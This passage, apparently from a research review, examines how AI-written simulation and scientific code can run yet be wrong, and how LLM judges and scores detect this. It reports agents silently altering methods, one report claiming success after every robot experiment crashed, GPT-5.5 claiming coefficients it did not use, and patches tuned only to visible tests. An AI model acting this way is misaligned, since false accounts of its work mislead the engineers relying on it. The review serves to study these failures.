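An AI agent that repeats a published experiment works from a still looser specification, which is to test the paper's claim by the paper's method. If the agent runs out of memory or cannot download a file, it may shrink the dataset, cut the training short or replace a component, and the code will still run. In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built ABE-Ralph to catch such changes. The system first turns the paper into a structured list of claims, datasets, required components and expected results. In one list, for a method of finding relevant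 passages of text, the expected result is that the right passage appears among the top 20 results in 78% of cases. Anything from 73% to 80% is accepted, and the method must also beat an older one called BM25.

After the experiment, ABE-Ralph makes three checks:

1. The numerical check is meant to test whether the method beats its rivals as it did in the paper, and whether its result m is close enough to the paper's result m*, so that |m − m*| / |m*| stays within a tolerance. The published procedure is weaker. It only checks whether the results file contains entries for the right datasets and method.
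2. For the semantic check, Claude receives the paper's claims and the agent's report, with instructions to act as a senior reviewer. It decides whether the experiment met the claims fully, partly or not at all.
3. The structural check searches the code for the required components, such as a particular part of a neural network.

Claude's decision is the final verdict, with two exceptions. A missing component changes the verdict to a failure, and a missing results file reduces a full pass to a partial one.

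Yu and colleagues had ABE-Ralph's own agent repeat experiments from 30 well-known machine-learning papers. They report that 93% of the runs executed robustly, but the audit found no faults in only 13 of the 30. The faults in the other 17 fell into five categories, often several at once.

| Category | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Core method missing or replaced | 5 | The agent never ran the older image generator that the new one was supposed to outpace |
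| Silent change of procedure | 6 | It trained a summarising model from scratch instead of starting from the pretrained one |
| Conclusion reversed by small scale | 4 | A cut-down network beat the full one because there was so little data |
| Right numbers under the wrong name | 2 | The results file said "acc" instead of "accuracy" |
| Incomplete experiment | 16 | The agent left out the paper's main dataset |

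Five of the 17 faulty runs were only incomplete or mislabelled. The other 12, out of 30 runs in total, had a fault that changed the method, the procedure or the conclusion. In one of the worst, all nine experiments with simulated walking and running robots crashed, but the report still claimed success at controlling them, based on the much simpler task of balancing a pole on a cart.

Some of the labels are debatable. The study labels one run as missing its core method, although the problem was unstable training. It also gives two different accounts of another run. In the main text, the agent replaced a text generator with a lookup of exact matches. In the appendix, the generator answered from memory when the document search failed.

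Yu and colleagues tested which check matters most by removing the instructions for each one in turn from the agent's prompts. The average score was 44.2 with every check in place. It fell by 5.5 points without the semantic check, 1.6 without the structural one and 0.7 without the numerical one. They conclude that the semantic check is the most important. However, the experiment measures how much the instructions help the agent do the work, and gives little evidence of how many faults each check detects.

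### Whether the judge can be trusted

The main objection to using models as judges is that they may reward code that only looks right, or make the same mistakes as the model that wrote it. SimBench offers the most evidence on the first point. Human experts decided which programs by 19 models were correct, and the researchers compared the resulting pass rates with other measures using rank correlation, where 1 means that two measures put the models in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

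| Measure | Rank correlation with experts' pass rates |
|---|---|
| Judge with expert's script and documentation | 0.69 |
| Judge with expert's script only | 0.57 |
| Automatic syntax check | 0.49 |
| Similarity to the expert's script (CodeBLEU) | 0.42 |
| Judge with documentation only | about 0.26 |
| Similarity to the expert's script (ROUGE) | 0.15 |

SimBench describes these as correlations over 1,938 individual programs, but correlating the 19 models' averages gives the same figures for the judge. The 0.26 is calculated from those averages. The results therefore show that a judge with an expert's script ranks models roughly as experts do, but not that it can tell whether a particular program is correct, which an engineer with one program needs to know.

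The judge without a script did much worse, which is a serious problem for the whole approach because its main appeal is for tasks that have no reference. That judge gave GPT-4o the second-highest average of the 19 models, yet the experts passed only 2% of GPT-4o's programs, the lowest rate of all. Something as minor as stray formatting may have caused the failures, since 98% of the programs also failed the syntax check. Whatever the cause, the judge's score did not indicate whether the programs worked. The small Gemini model in Oza and colleagues' experiment with altered records was also too generous. These judges were small or are now dated, and stronger ones may well do better.

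There is less evidence on shared mistakes. SimBench tried three judging models, and their scores correlated at 0.82 to 0.95, although their average marks ranged from 32 to 39. All three were OpenAI models, and SimBench warns that judges with similar training data may agree because they share a bias. GPT-4o-mini, one of the three judges, got the highest marks of the 19 models, but the experts also passed more of its programs than any other model's, which is mildly reassuring.

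In the other two studies, the judge is even closer to the writer. DeepSeek-V3 helps write ChatCFD's files and was one of two judges of its summaries. ABE-Ralph uses Claude both to carry out experiments and to review reports. Kumar warns that hallucinations get worse when the agents that draft and review a simulation share prompts and context, which is one reason some systems separate the coder from the tester.

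A direct way to measure a judge's error rate is to plant known faults in correct programs and count how many of the faulty programs the judge passes. SimBench's 25 faulty scripts were suitable for this, but the researchers used them to tune the judge's instructions. Oza and colleagues mention that the developers of AI CFD Scientist used planted failures to test a model that inspects pictures of the flow. The papers on ChatCFD and ABE-Ralph report neither such a test nor how often the systems' verdicts match those of independent human reviewers.

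## How often running code is wrong, and whether stronger models change that

All four ways of checking a program take time or expertise. That effort is worthwhile only if programs that run are wrong fairly often, and it will stay worthwhile only if this remains true as models improve.

Song and colleagues made the most direct count in their MooseBench audit of May 2026. Each model wrote an input file for each of the 220 tasks, then tried to repair it using only the software's run log as feedback. The same fixed program filled mechanical gaps, such as a missing grid or output block, for every model. The researchers then scored the files against the experts' contracts.

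| Model | Ran | Good execution | False execution | False share of those that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.2% | 43.2% | 40.0% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 42.3% | 40.0% | 49% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 74.1% | 35.0% | 39.1% | 53% |

The first three percentages are shares of all 220 tasks. The last column divides false executions by the number of programs that ran, which is the figure an engineer needs once her program has run. For these models, about half of the programs that ran did not meet their specification.

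This figure is approximate. The audit's lenient test for running did not require convergence, so some of these programs would have crashed later, and the user would have noticed. A file with a wrong conductivity can still reach the pass mark of 0.85, but a harmless file that leaves an insulated wall to the software's default may fall below it. Someone would have to reread the files to determine which of these errors matters more.

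The false share of runs also depends on how much effort goes into making the programs run. In a separate test, DeepSeek V4 Flash was given extracts from MOOSE's documentation. Without repair, 41.8% of its files ran, and 16.4% of all files were false executions. With a round of repair and the gap-filling program, 74.1% ran and 38.2% were false. About two thirds of the additional runs were false, which raised the false share of runs from 39% to 52%. This is not very surprising, since a run log shows what stopped the program but not whether a boundary condition is of the wrong type.

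The best reason to measure false execution separately is that models with similar success rates can differ in how often they produce it. Before repair, 25.5% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's files were good executions. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model, had a similar rate, 23.6%, in a supplementary test with execution-only repair. But 54% of Gemini's runs were false, compared with 39% of DeepSeek's. Success rates alone would make the two models look equally safe, although a Gemini user would more often be misled by a program that runs but is wrong.

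### What the models get wrong

Boundary conditions were the most common fault. The table shows the share of each model's 220 files, including those that would not run, that contained each kind of error before any repair.

| Kind of error | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary conditions | 56% | 60% | 66% |
| Coefficients | 35% | 45% | 37% |
| Missing or extra terms | 35% | 25% | 40% |
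| Time scheme | 10% | 8% | 19% |
| Initial conditions | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The models do well on initial conditions partly because steady problems don't have any. Across these three models and the weaker GPT-4.1-mini, only 19% of the files with a boundary error had no other kind of error. The files with only boundary errors still scored just 0.74 on average, so a boundary error alone is often enough to push a file below the pass mark.

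The large differences between types of physics remained after execution-only repair. The three models' average scores were between 0.79 and 0.93 on heat conduction, but between 0.19 and 0.52 on problems that combine heat, flow and deformation in porous material. A low average doesn't always mean many false executions, because files that fail to run also lower it.

### The same gap in other kinds of code

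Companies that rent servers, databases and networks from a cloud provider often describe them in text files called infrastructure code. The provider's system builds whatever the file describes, so a file can deploy successfully and still set up the wrong thing.

*Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on DPIaC-Eval, a benchmark of 153 tasks for Amazon's cloud. Each model received the error messages and revised its file until the file deployed in a real test account or the attempts ran out. Claude 3.5 succeeded on 30.2% of the tasks at the first attempt and on 95.5% within 15 attempts. To check whether the files also did what users wanted, a cloud engineer listed the necessary components and settings for 51 randomly chosen tasks. On average across the six models, 25.2% of the files contained everything on the list.

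Song and colleagues quote the 95.5% deployment rate alongside the 25.2% rate for meeting the user's intent, but the first is Claude 3.5's result on 153 tasks and the second is an average of six models on 51. Claude 3.5 met the intent on 13 of those 51 tasks (25.5%), so using its own figure hardly changes the conclusion. Nearly all its files deployed, but about three quarters of those examined lacked something the engineer considered necessary. Some of these files may reflect reasonable guesses, because users often describe such requirements ambiguously, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

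These models are old, but the shift from code that fails visibly to code that runs but does the wrong thing seems to have continued. According to *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments* (2026), syntax is no longer the main obstacle for the strongest models on a newer benchmark of infrastructure code.

Programs can also pass tests and still be wrong. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-bench Science*, gave eight AI agents 119 tasks from 98 real scientific software projects. One task concerns a program that compares sets of genome regions. The program stopped counting one set as soon as it reached the end of the other, so it calculated its statistics from incomplete counts. The agents could run a set of visible tests while they worked. Afterwards, the researchers ran hidden tests with other inputs, such as different scales, boundary values or orderings.

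In these results from August 2026, the agents averaged between 93% and 100% on the visible tests but passed every hidden test on only 14% to 48% of the tasks. Passing every hidden test is a strict standard. Claude Opus 5, the most successful model, met it on 48% of the tasks, though it averaged 75% on the hidden tests. The task descriptions deliberately omit the location of the fault, so some failed repairs may have missed a requirement that the instructions only implied.

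Agents do even worse when they have to write a whole program from a scientific paper. In *PRBench*, Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) had agents reproduce the numerical results of 30 physics papers. The agents received only the paper and the task instructions, and a grading agent compared their work with an expert's reproduction. The best one, OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 78% for understanding the method, 43% for its code and 21% for the accuracy of its data. Its overall score was 34%, because data accuracy makes up 60% of the grade. Complete success required more than 90% on each of four measures, and no agent achieved it on any paper.

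Some of these failures were false executions. In a task on shaping very short laser pulses, the agent left out a step that reorders the data before a Fourier transform. As a result, the pulse's centre moved by 500 femtoseconds and nearly every intensity in the output was zero. In another task, the agent wrote a simulation of a quantum system but drew the figures from preset formulas instead of the simulation's results. Other programs ran out of memory or time, which a user would notice. Qiu and colleagues describe these failures without counting each kind, so PRBench does not give a rate of false execution.

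On well-defined calculations, the rate can be far lower. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, used 436 problems from 13 textbooks on the atmosphere and air pollution. A model had to write a Python function that returned the answer. It had up to five attempts to produce code that ran, but it could not retry after a wrong answer. An answer counted as correct if every requested quantity was within 5% of the reference. In this August 2026 test, GPT-5.5 with reasoning mode on solved 97.6% of the problems, so its code ran but gave a wrong answer on at most 2.4% of them.

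Even a rate that low can be a problem in a larger project. Suppose a project needs 30 such calculations, each with an independent 2.4% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.976³⁰, or about 52%.

### Why the rates cannot be pooled

These studies agree that running and being right are different things, but it would make no sense to average their results.

| Study | What counted as running | What counted as right | Share right |
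|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | A solve started, or no early error | Fidelity score of at least 0.85 | 35–43% |
| Zhang and colleagues | The file deployed | All required components and settings | 22–31% |
| Xu and colleagues | No separate measure; visible tests | Every hidden test passed | 14–48% |
| Qiu and colleagues | No separate measure | Over 90% on four measures | 0% |
| Ran and colleagues | The program returned a usable answer | Every quantity within 5% | 41–98% |

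Changing the definition of a false execution can triple the measured rate. All five rod programs from the first section run. With the simplified fidelity score and a pass mark of 0.85, one of them (20%) is a false execution, the program without a time derivative. If a tester compares the final temperature at the right end instead, three (60%) are false executions, and the program without a time derivative is not among them. ChatCFD's figure, about one in six of the simulations that ran, uses another definition.

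The tasks differ even more than the definitions. Ran and colleagues removed every problem that was ambiguous or had more than one defensible answer, while a physics paper often leaves out details such as the starting guess or the step size. Some models could also revise their work up to 15 times, while others had a single round of repair.

### What stronger models change

Comparisons within one study avoid most of these difficulties, because all the models face the same tasks and rules. Song and colleagues put three weaker or cheaper models through the same procedure in supplementary tests. Only 25.5% of the files from the weakest, GPT-4.1-mini (April 2025), ran, and 21.8% of all its files were false executions. GPT-5.4, released almost a year later, produced nearly twice as many false executions, 40.0%, because far more of its files ran. Among the files that ran, however, the false share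 fell from about 85% to 49%. A stronger model can therefore produce more false executions overall even though the files that run are more likely to be correct. Similarly, in PDEAgent-Bench, more of the stronger models' failures came from programs that ran but were inaccurate or too slow.

Among the other five models, the false share ranged only from 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model than Claude Sonnet 4.6, to 54% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, with the three main models in between. Each share has a margin of error of seven to nine points, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

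Better models of this generation may have improved at writing files that run, but not at the physics. Alternatively, the scoring itself may keep the share high, for instance if it penalises files that rely on the default of zero flux. The results are consistent with either explanation.

The infrastructure study shows a similar pattern. Within 15 attempts, GPT-4o deployed 55.2% of its files and Claude 3.5 deployed 95.5%, but they met the intent of 21.6% and 25.5% of tasks, a difference of two tasks out of 51. Claude 3.7 had the best result for intent, 31.4%. Feedback about deployment errors evidently improved deployment much more than it improved how often the files met the intent.

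On textbook calculations, by contrast, stronger models failed far less often. The failure rate fell from 59% for Qwen-2.5-72B, an older open model, to 2.4% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 had a small advantage because, where a textbook gave no answer, the researchers kept a problem only if GPT-5.5 and two other models agreed on the answer. That could account for a few percentage points of the difference, but not most of it.

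Ran and colleagues also tested whether the models were merely repeating familiar methods. They used 67 "traps", each of which changes one condition of a problem so that the usual method gives a wrong answer, for instance by moving the problem outside the range where an approximation holds. Among the traps whose original problem a model had solved, the failure rate ranged from 36% for the most vulnerable of nine model configurations to 3% for the least vulnerable. The 3% probably understates the failure rate on new traps of this kind, because GPT-5.5 proposed 62 of the 67 and the researchers kept only those that a strong model could solve. In the clearest case of an approximation used outside its range, seven of the nine configurations returned exactly the wrong numbers the researchers had predicted.

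Strong models also sometimes ignored an explicit instruction. One of the textbook problems asks how an emission spreads downwind on an overcast night and specifies Turner's coefficients for the width of the plume. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that ran but used Briggs's coefficients, while claiming to have used Turner's. Across all the models, only 2 of 48 attempts gave the right answer. The paper presents this problem as an illustration and leaves it out of its statistics on the limits of strong models.

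Qwen3.5-397B passed every hidden test on 14% of software repair tasks, and Claude Opus 5 did so on 48%. Xu and colleagues inspected the failed attempts by hand and assigned one cause to each.

| Cause of failure | Qwen3.5-397B | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or incomplete scientific concept | 26 | 24 |
| Only the visible symptom repaired | 15 | 2 |
| Only part of the software repaired | 33 | 21 |
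| Repair works only for the observed cases | 28 | 11 |
| The run or evaluation did not finish | 0 | 4 |

Claude Opus 5 made almost as many conceptual errors as the much weaker model, and did better mainly because its repairs were more thorough. This may not hold for other strong models, since GPT-5.6 Sol made fewer conceptual errors (18) but repaired only the symptom 13 times. Giving the agents more scientific background did not reliably help. On 91 tasks, the extra background raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's success rate from 16% to 23% but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's from 36% to 32%. GPT-5.6 Sol's drop was a net loss of four tasks, which could be due to chance.

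Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are the newest models in these five studies, and stronger ones have appeared since August 2026. The best score on the extended FEM-Bench was 87.1% in November 2026, which suggests continued progress on code for computational mechanics, though a later section looks at what that benchmark measures. Stronger models seem to have made false executions rare where the problem is complete and the method is standard. By mid-2026, they had made less progress on tasks where an agent must infer what the user needs or make many parts of a program work together.

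Researchers could largely settle whether the problem will last by running one frozen benchmark on successive models. MooseBench would be a reasonable choice. The descriptions, repair procedure and scoring would stay the same each time, but a program would count as having run only if its solver converged. With about 180 runs per model, a simple comparison could detect a fall of roughly ten percentage points in the share of false executions. Because Song and colleagues have published the tasks and reference files, later models may have seen the answers in training. Testers could guard against this by changing the numbers in each task, as Ran and colleagues did with 346 of their problems. Experts should also read a sample of the runs scored as false executions from each model. If many of them are harmless, the share of about one half in the current audit is due more to the scoring than to the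 models.

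## Whether a correct setup and a correct answer go together

A wrong setup usually produces wrong numbers, so checking a program's equations should mostly give the same verdict as checking its answers. But the two checks can disagree even in problems as simple as the rod, and each misses some faults that the other detects.

### Wrong setups that give the right answer

Take a version of the rod with its left end fixed at 100 degrees and its right end at 20. In the steady state the heat equation is

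k d²T/dx² = 0

Dividing both sides by k removes the conductivity. The temperature falls in a straight line and is 60 degrees in the middle, whatever the rod is made of. A program with a conductivity of 0.3 instead of 3 therefore passes any comparison of final temperatures, however strict the tolerance. But the heat flow is k × 80, so the correct program gives 240 watts per square metre and the wrong one gives 24. An engineer who used the wrong program to size a cooling system would make it ten times too small.

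A tester could catch this fault by comparing heat flows, or temperatures at an earlier time. If the whole rod starts at 20 degrees, its middle reaches 60 degrees within a week with the correct conductivity, but only about 39 with the wrong one.

The type of boundary condition can be just as hard to see. Suppose the right end loses heat to its surroundings with a heat-transfer coefficient of 2,000, roughly what fast-flowing water gives, instead of 2. The balance is then

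3 × (100 − T) = 2000 × (T − 20)

and the end settles at 20.12 degrees. A program that simply fixes it at 20 is wrong by 0.12 degrees there, and by about 0.11% over the whole rod. That is within the median limit of 0.23% in PDEAgent-Bench and far within the 10% that *MarkovSim* (2026), a study of an agent for engineering simulations, allows because sound models can differ by several percent.

Fixing the end at 20 degrees causes an error there of 80/(1 + hL/k), where L is the rod's length. The error is 48 degrees when h = 2 and 0.12 degrees when h = 2,000. Many engineers would accept the second program as a reasonable approximation, but reusing it for an air-cooled rod would cause a problem because it contains no heat-transfer coefficient to change.

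In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) compared their own reference models with factory simulations built by Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. One task was to find the best way to divide storage space between machines. In two attempts, Sonnet read the task's minutes as hours. Both simulations found the same best arrangement as the reference, although their output per hour was 60 times too low. Slowing everything down by the same factor doesn't change which arrangement is fastest, so a test that checked only the arrangement would have passed both simulations.

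The most common mistake in that study also left most of the answers correct. In 15 attempts, the agent stopped two machines during the operator's break but did not stop the operator, who then counted as busy while waiting with a half-finished part. The factory's output and queues were correct, but the operator's busy time came out as 94% instead of 88%. The comparison caught the mistake only because it included that percentage.

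Testers can reduce the problem by comparing more quantities. *OSWorld-Science* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate scientific software, describes a run that reported the correct drag on an object but an iteration count of 1 instead of the reference value of 27. It recommends asking for quantities like the iteration count because they expose silent setup errors. But the count also depends on the solver's settings, so a tester who compares it could reject a sound simulation. The heat flow in the rod is a safer choice because any correct program should reproduce it.

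### Right equations that give the wrong answer

The opposite happens when a file contains every requested term and condition but has one wrong number. The table compares four faulty rod programs. The fidelity scores come from the simplified calculation used earlier, and the temperature errors are relative errors over the whole rod, calculated from temperatures in degrees Celsius.

| Requested right end | Fault | Fidelity score | Error in final temperatures | Error in heat flow |
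|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooled, h = 2 | Fixed at 20 °C | 0.86 | 33% | 150% |
| Cooled, h = 2,000 | Fixed at 20 °C | 0.86 | 0.11% | 0.15% |
| Cooled, h = 2 | Conductivity 0.3 | 0.93 | 26% | 78% |
| Fixed at 20 °C | Conductivity 0.3 | 0.93 | 0% | 90% |

The same fault always gets the same score, whether it ruins the answer or hardly changes it.

Song and colleagues examined this relationship in MOOSE with 30 pairs of simulation files, one correct and one altered in each pair. Some alterations were simple controlled edits, and others were changes to MooseBench's reference files. The alterations included wrong structure, wrong boundary values and wrong coefficients, similar to the errors that models had made. They ran both files in each pair and calculated the relative error of the altered file's final solution, again as the square root of the normalised mean squared error.

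All the simulations converged, so a test that only checks whether a program runs would have caught none of the faults. Structural faults, such as a missing term, lowered the Intent Fidelity Score, but wrong coefficients could leave it close to 1 even when the solution had a large error.

The score is designed to fall when a term is missing, so the result for structural faults is not surprising. The more useful finding is that the score can miss wrong coefficients. The researchers chose the alterations themselves, so the 30 pairs show that the score can miss serious errors, but not how often it does. The error measure can also miss faults, because it uses only the final solution. For example, it would be zero for the rod program that omits the time derivative if both runs had reached the steady state.

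Two other results give some idea of how common coefficient faults are. When four models wrote files directly from the descriptions, 766 files were imperfect but could be parsed, and 12.5% of these had faults only in coefficients or materials. Song and colleagues also surveyed files from their correction procedure, in which GPT-5.4 wrote the contracts and DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote and corrected the code. Of the 176 files with comparable coefficient and material facts, 32 (18%) had a high fidelity score but a low Material Consistency Score, the share of those facts that a file reproduces. The survey found 593 mismatches, nearly half in material properties and the rest in kernels, boundary conditions and the choice of material model.

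These faults are easy to correct once someone has found them. DeepSeek V4 Flash received 22 of the faulty files, each with only a list of its mismatched facts as feedback.

| Average for the 22 files | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Material Consistency Score | 0.316 | 0.985 |
| Mismatched facts per file | 3.91 | 0.05 |
| Intent Fidelity Score | 0.959 | 0.987 |

All but one file reached a perfect material score. However, the list pointed the model to the faults, and an engineer without a reference file would first have to work out the correct facts from her own description. The test also measures success with the same score that produced the list, so comparing the solutions before and after the repair would be better evidence.

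Correcting a file's equations may make its coefficients worse. The next table shows two parts of the fidelity score, averaged over all 220 tasks, for files the models wrote directly and files they wrote from a contract and then corrected.

| Model | Terms, direct | Terms, corrected | Coefficients, direct | Coefficients, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
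| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.54 |

The overall score rose for all three models because it gives terms more weight than coefficients. Part of the drop in the coefficient score may be false alarms, because the instructions tell the model to put the exact values in the file's materials block, where the checking program may not detect them. Running the corrected files and comparing their solutions with the reference solutions would show how much of the drop is real.

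When a test checks the numbers in the setup, correct setups and correct answers go together much more closely. Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), using simulations of connected bodies, such as the swinging balls of a Newton's cradle. Each model wrote 1,000 simulations, covering 50 tasks with 20 random sets of parameters each. The researchers' software represents each simulation as a network of bodies, joints and loads. It first checks whether the connections match those in an expert's simulation, then whether the parameters match too. Separately, it compares the position of every body throughout the run with its position in the expert's simulation.

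| Model | Connections match | Connections and parameters match | Motion matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.2% | 93.2% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.2% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
| Average of the eight best open-weight models | 88.6% | 76.0% | 77.5% |

For the open-weight models, at least 11% of the simulations had the right connections but the wrong motion. The rates for parameters and motion differ by only one to three percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 passed every check in 91.4% of the tests, so at most 1.8% of its simulations matched the expert's parameters but not the motion. At least 2.9% moved correctly although something in the setup differed from the expert's version. This can happen when a parameter doesn't affect the motion, such as the mass of a body in free fall.

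This test made the two checks more likely to agree. The software copied the expert's solver settings into every program, so a model could not choose a bad time step, and comparing the whole motion reveals more than comparing one final number. Still, neither check could replace the other. The network comparison can't check a force defined as a function of time, so only the motion reveals a mistake in it. A program can also represent a spring and a damper as one object or two. The motion is the same but the networks differ, so comparing setups alone would reject a correct simulation.

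### Answers that nobody can recompute

Comparing answers only makes sense if the reported number came from the simulation. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result*, examined this for simulations of wind around buildings. Their November 2026 benchmark, UrbanWind-AgentBench, contains 200 tasks, and they tested agents on 30 that use OpenFOAM and have independent references. One task compares the wind over ground of three roughnesses. The inlet wind speed, wind direction, grid and turbulence model must stay the same in all three simulations to isolate the effect of roughness.

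An agent can earn 100 points per task. Up to 60 make up what the researchers call the structural score:

| Requirement | Points |
|---|---|
| All required files are present | 15 |
| A program can read them | 10 |
| Records link the commands, logs and results | 15 |
| Raw solver output is included | 10 |
| Reported values can be traced to raw files | 5 |
| A note gives conclusions, evidence and limits | 5 |

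The other 40 points form the numerical score, whose parts vary by task. In one task on wind profiles, the agent earns 12 points for sound raw data, 8 for reported tables that match that data, 5 for a main result that the scorer can recompute, and 15 for agreement with the reference.

In the wind benchmark, "structural" refers to files and records, so an agent could solve the wrong equation and still earn all 60 structural points if its records were in order. Song and colleagues use "structural error" to mean a wrong term or condition in the equations.

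The base agent was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in a simple loop of thinking, running commands and reading the output. It earned at least 60 points on 28 of the 30 tasks, but numerical credit on only 6. For the other simulations, the scorer could not recompute the numbers from the files the agent delivered. Some of those numbers may have been right, so the missing credit doesn't show that the simulations had correct equations and wrong answers.

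In one task, the agent had to compare air exchange in three simulations with different heating. It ran all three but left the first one's raw velocity measurements out of its list of evidence. The scorer could not recompute the main result, so the agent got no numerical points and a total of 60.

Another task required velocities at 52 points and 20 output times. Each velocity has three components, so the table should have been 20 × 52 × 3, but at one stage an agent produced a 52 × 3 table. It lacked the time dimension, so nobody could check the result against the raw data.

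That agent was running in WindPilot, the researchers' own framework, which looks for such faults before the agent submits its work. WindPilot keeps track of the task's requirements and records which run produced each file. Ordinary code then checks the settings and files and recomputes results where it can. If these checks pass, the same language model reviews the evidence. In the task with the lost time dimension, the agent exported the table again and eventually scored 90 points. The base agent used up its 150 steps on that task and scored 30.

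| Result on 30 tasks | Base agent | WindPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with numerical credit | 6 | 17 |
| Tasks with at least 80 points | 3 | 10 |
| Tasks with full marks | 0 | 3 |
| Average score | 62.5 | 72.5 |
| Average number of steps | 130 | 105 |

The improvement seems to come from checking during the work. A separate environment and a statement of the requirements made no difference on their own, with averages of 62.6 and 62.3 on the 28 tasks that allow a comparison. The average rose to 70.5 when the researchers added the checks, the review and time management. Most of the 101 distinct faults that the automatic checks found were clerical. Of these 101, 62 were missing or unreadable files, and 15 were reported values that did not match the raw data.

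WindPilot helped much less with longer flow simulations than with inlet and boundary conditions. On 13 tasks about inlet and boundary conditions, the average score rose from 56.5 to 75.0, but on 16 tasks with longer flow simulations it rose only from 67.4 to 68.6. Each agent attempted each task once, so the size of the overall gain is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 3.6 to 16.7 points.

An answer can also earn numerical credit without being correct. In the heating task, the automatic checks passed even though the heat flow from the ground differed from the specification. The model's review caught this, and the agent corrected the condition and reran all three simulations. A second review found that its scripts did not reproduce the reported results, and the agent fixed that too. It finished with 85 points, including 25 for raw data, matching tables and a result the scorer could recompute.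 The researchers list no points for agreement with the reference. The result was usable by their definition because somebody could recompute it, but this doesn't show that it was correct.

### What would show which checks to combine

Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira applied several kinds of check to the same factory simulations. They planted 45 faults in correct models and also examined 243 attempts by agents. Those attempts included 207 valid models and 30 that ran but gave wrong results.

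| Check | Planted faults caught, of 45 | Agents' silent errors caught, of 30 | False alarms, of 207 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model builds and runs | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Eight checks of its behaviour | 11 | 16 | 21 |
| Comparison with a reference | 32 | Used to define them | Used to define them |

The behaviour checks test, for example, whether parts disappear or an operator works at a stopped machine. They caught no planted fault that the other two checks had missed. Of the 16 silent errors they caught, 15 were the mistake about the operator's break, which the researchers already knew about when they wrote the checks. The other was a wrong time unit, which the checks flagged by accident. This evidence suggests that such checks add little when a reference is available, and that without one they are useful mainly against mistakes somebody has anticipated.

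At least nine planted faults escaped all three kinds of check. The study did not compare the setup with the specification. Doing so might have caught some of these faults, and might also have caught the wrong time units, because the models with those units were internally consistent but solved a different problem.

A reference can be wrong. In a larger test, an agent rebuilt a published simulation of a welding workshop. The agent's models disagreed with the published one, which led the researchers to a mistake in the experts' rule for the cranes. After they corrected it, the models agreed to within 1%. When two models disagree, somebody still has to read both setups to find out which is wrong.

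The most useful next experiment would run every file that models have written for MooseBench alongside the expert's file for the same task. For each pair, researchers would record the fidelity score, the material score, the results of any physical checks and the differences in several outputs. Those outputs should include the quantity the user asked for and, for each coefficient, at least one quantity that changes with it, such as the heat flow in the rod. Experts would then read the files on which the measures disagree and decide which contain real faults. Counting the faults that each check alone caught, its false alarms and the resources it used would show which checks are worth combining.

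Researchers should also repeat the runs with changed inputs, because a wrong setup can give the right answer for one set of values by luck. For instance, lowering the heat-transfer coefficient from 2,000 to 2 would expose the error in the program that fixes the rod's end at 20 degrees.

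## What a graded score adds to pass or fail, and what it hides

After checking a program, a tester has to turn the findings into a verdict. A pass-or-fail test accepts the program only if everything that counts is right. For example, CFDLLMBench requires full marks on every measure. A graded score, such as the Intent Fidelity Score (IFS), gives credit for the parts that are right.

### What partial credit shows

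A graded score can separate a near miss from a program that solves a different problem. One MooseBench task concerns a steel component that absorbs carbon while oil cools it. A file written directly from the description scored 0.894. Song and colleagues also asked for a minimal file that MOOSE would accept. That file left out the carbon, reduced the two-dimensional component to a line and replaced the oil cooling with a fixed temperature. It ran but scored 0.415. A test that requires every checkpoint would fail both files.

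*Autonomous Quantum Simulation through Large Language Model Agents* (2026) grades code from 0 to 10 for a similar reason. A 4 means the code is nearly correct but has wrong parameters or one or two bugs that an expert could easily fix. A 2 means the code is incomplete and gives no usable results. Someone deciding whether to repair a program or start again needs to know the difference.

Partial credit also shows progress that pass rates miss. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 changes to large software projects. Four of the models earned full credit in only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs, so their pass rates do little to distinguish them. With partial credit, they scored between 32.2% and 40.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly ahead of the other three.

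Partial credit can hide how often a model finishes the whole task. In the same results, Qwen 3.8 Max and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored almost the same, 33.5% and 32.5%, but DeepSeek completed the whole task in 15 of its 500 runs and Qwen in only 5. These numbers are small, but a user who needs finished work would care more about them than about the score.

### One wrong wall

The rod program that fixes the right end at 20 degrees gets almost everything right and has a simplified score of 0.86, but it is useless for sizing a cooling system. Its score is high because it is an average, so the correct parts make up for the wrong one. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) calls such a score "compensatory", a term from decision theory. In a non-compensatory score, a bad result on any critical item limits the total.

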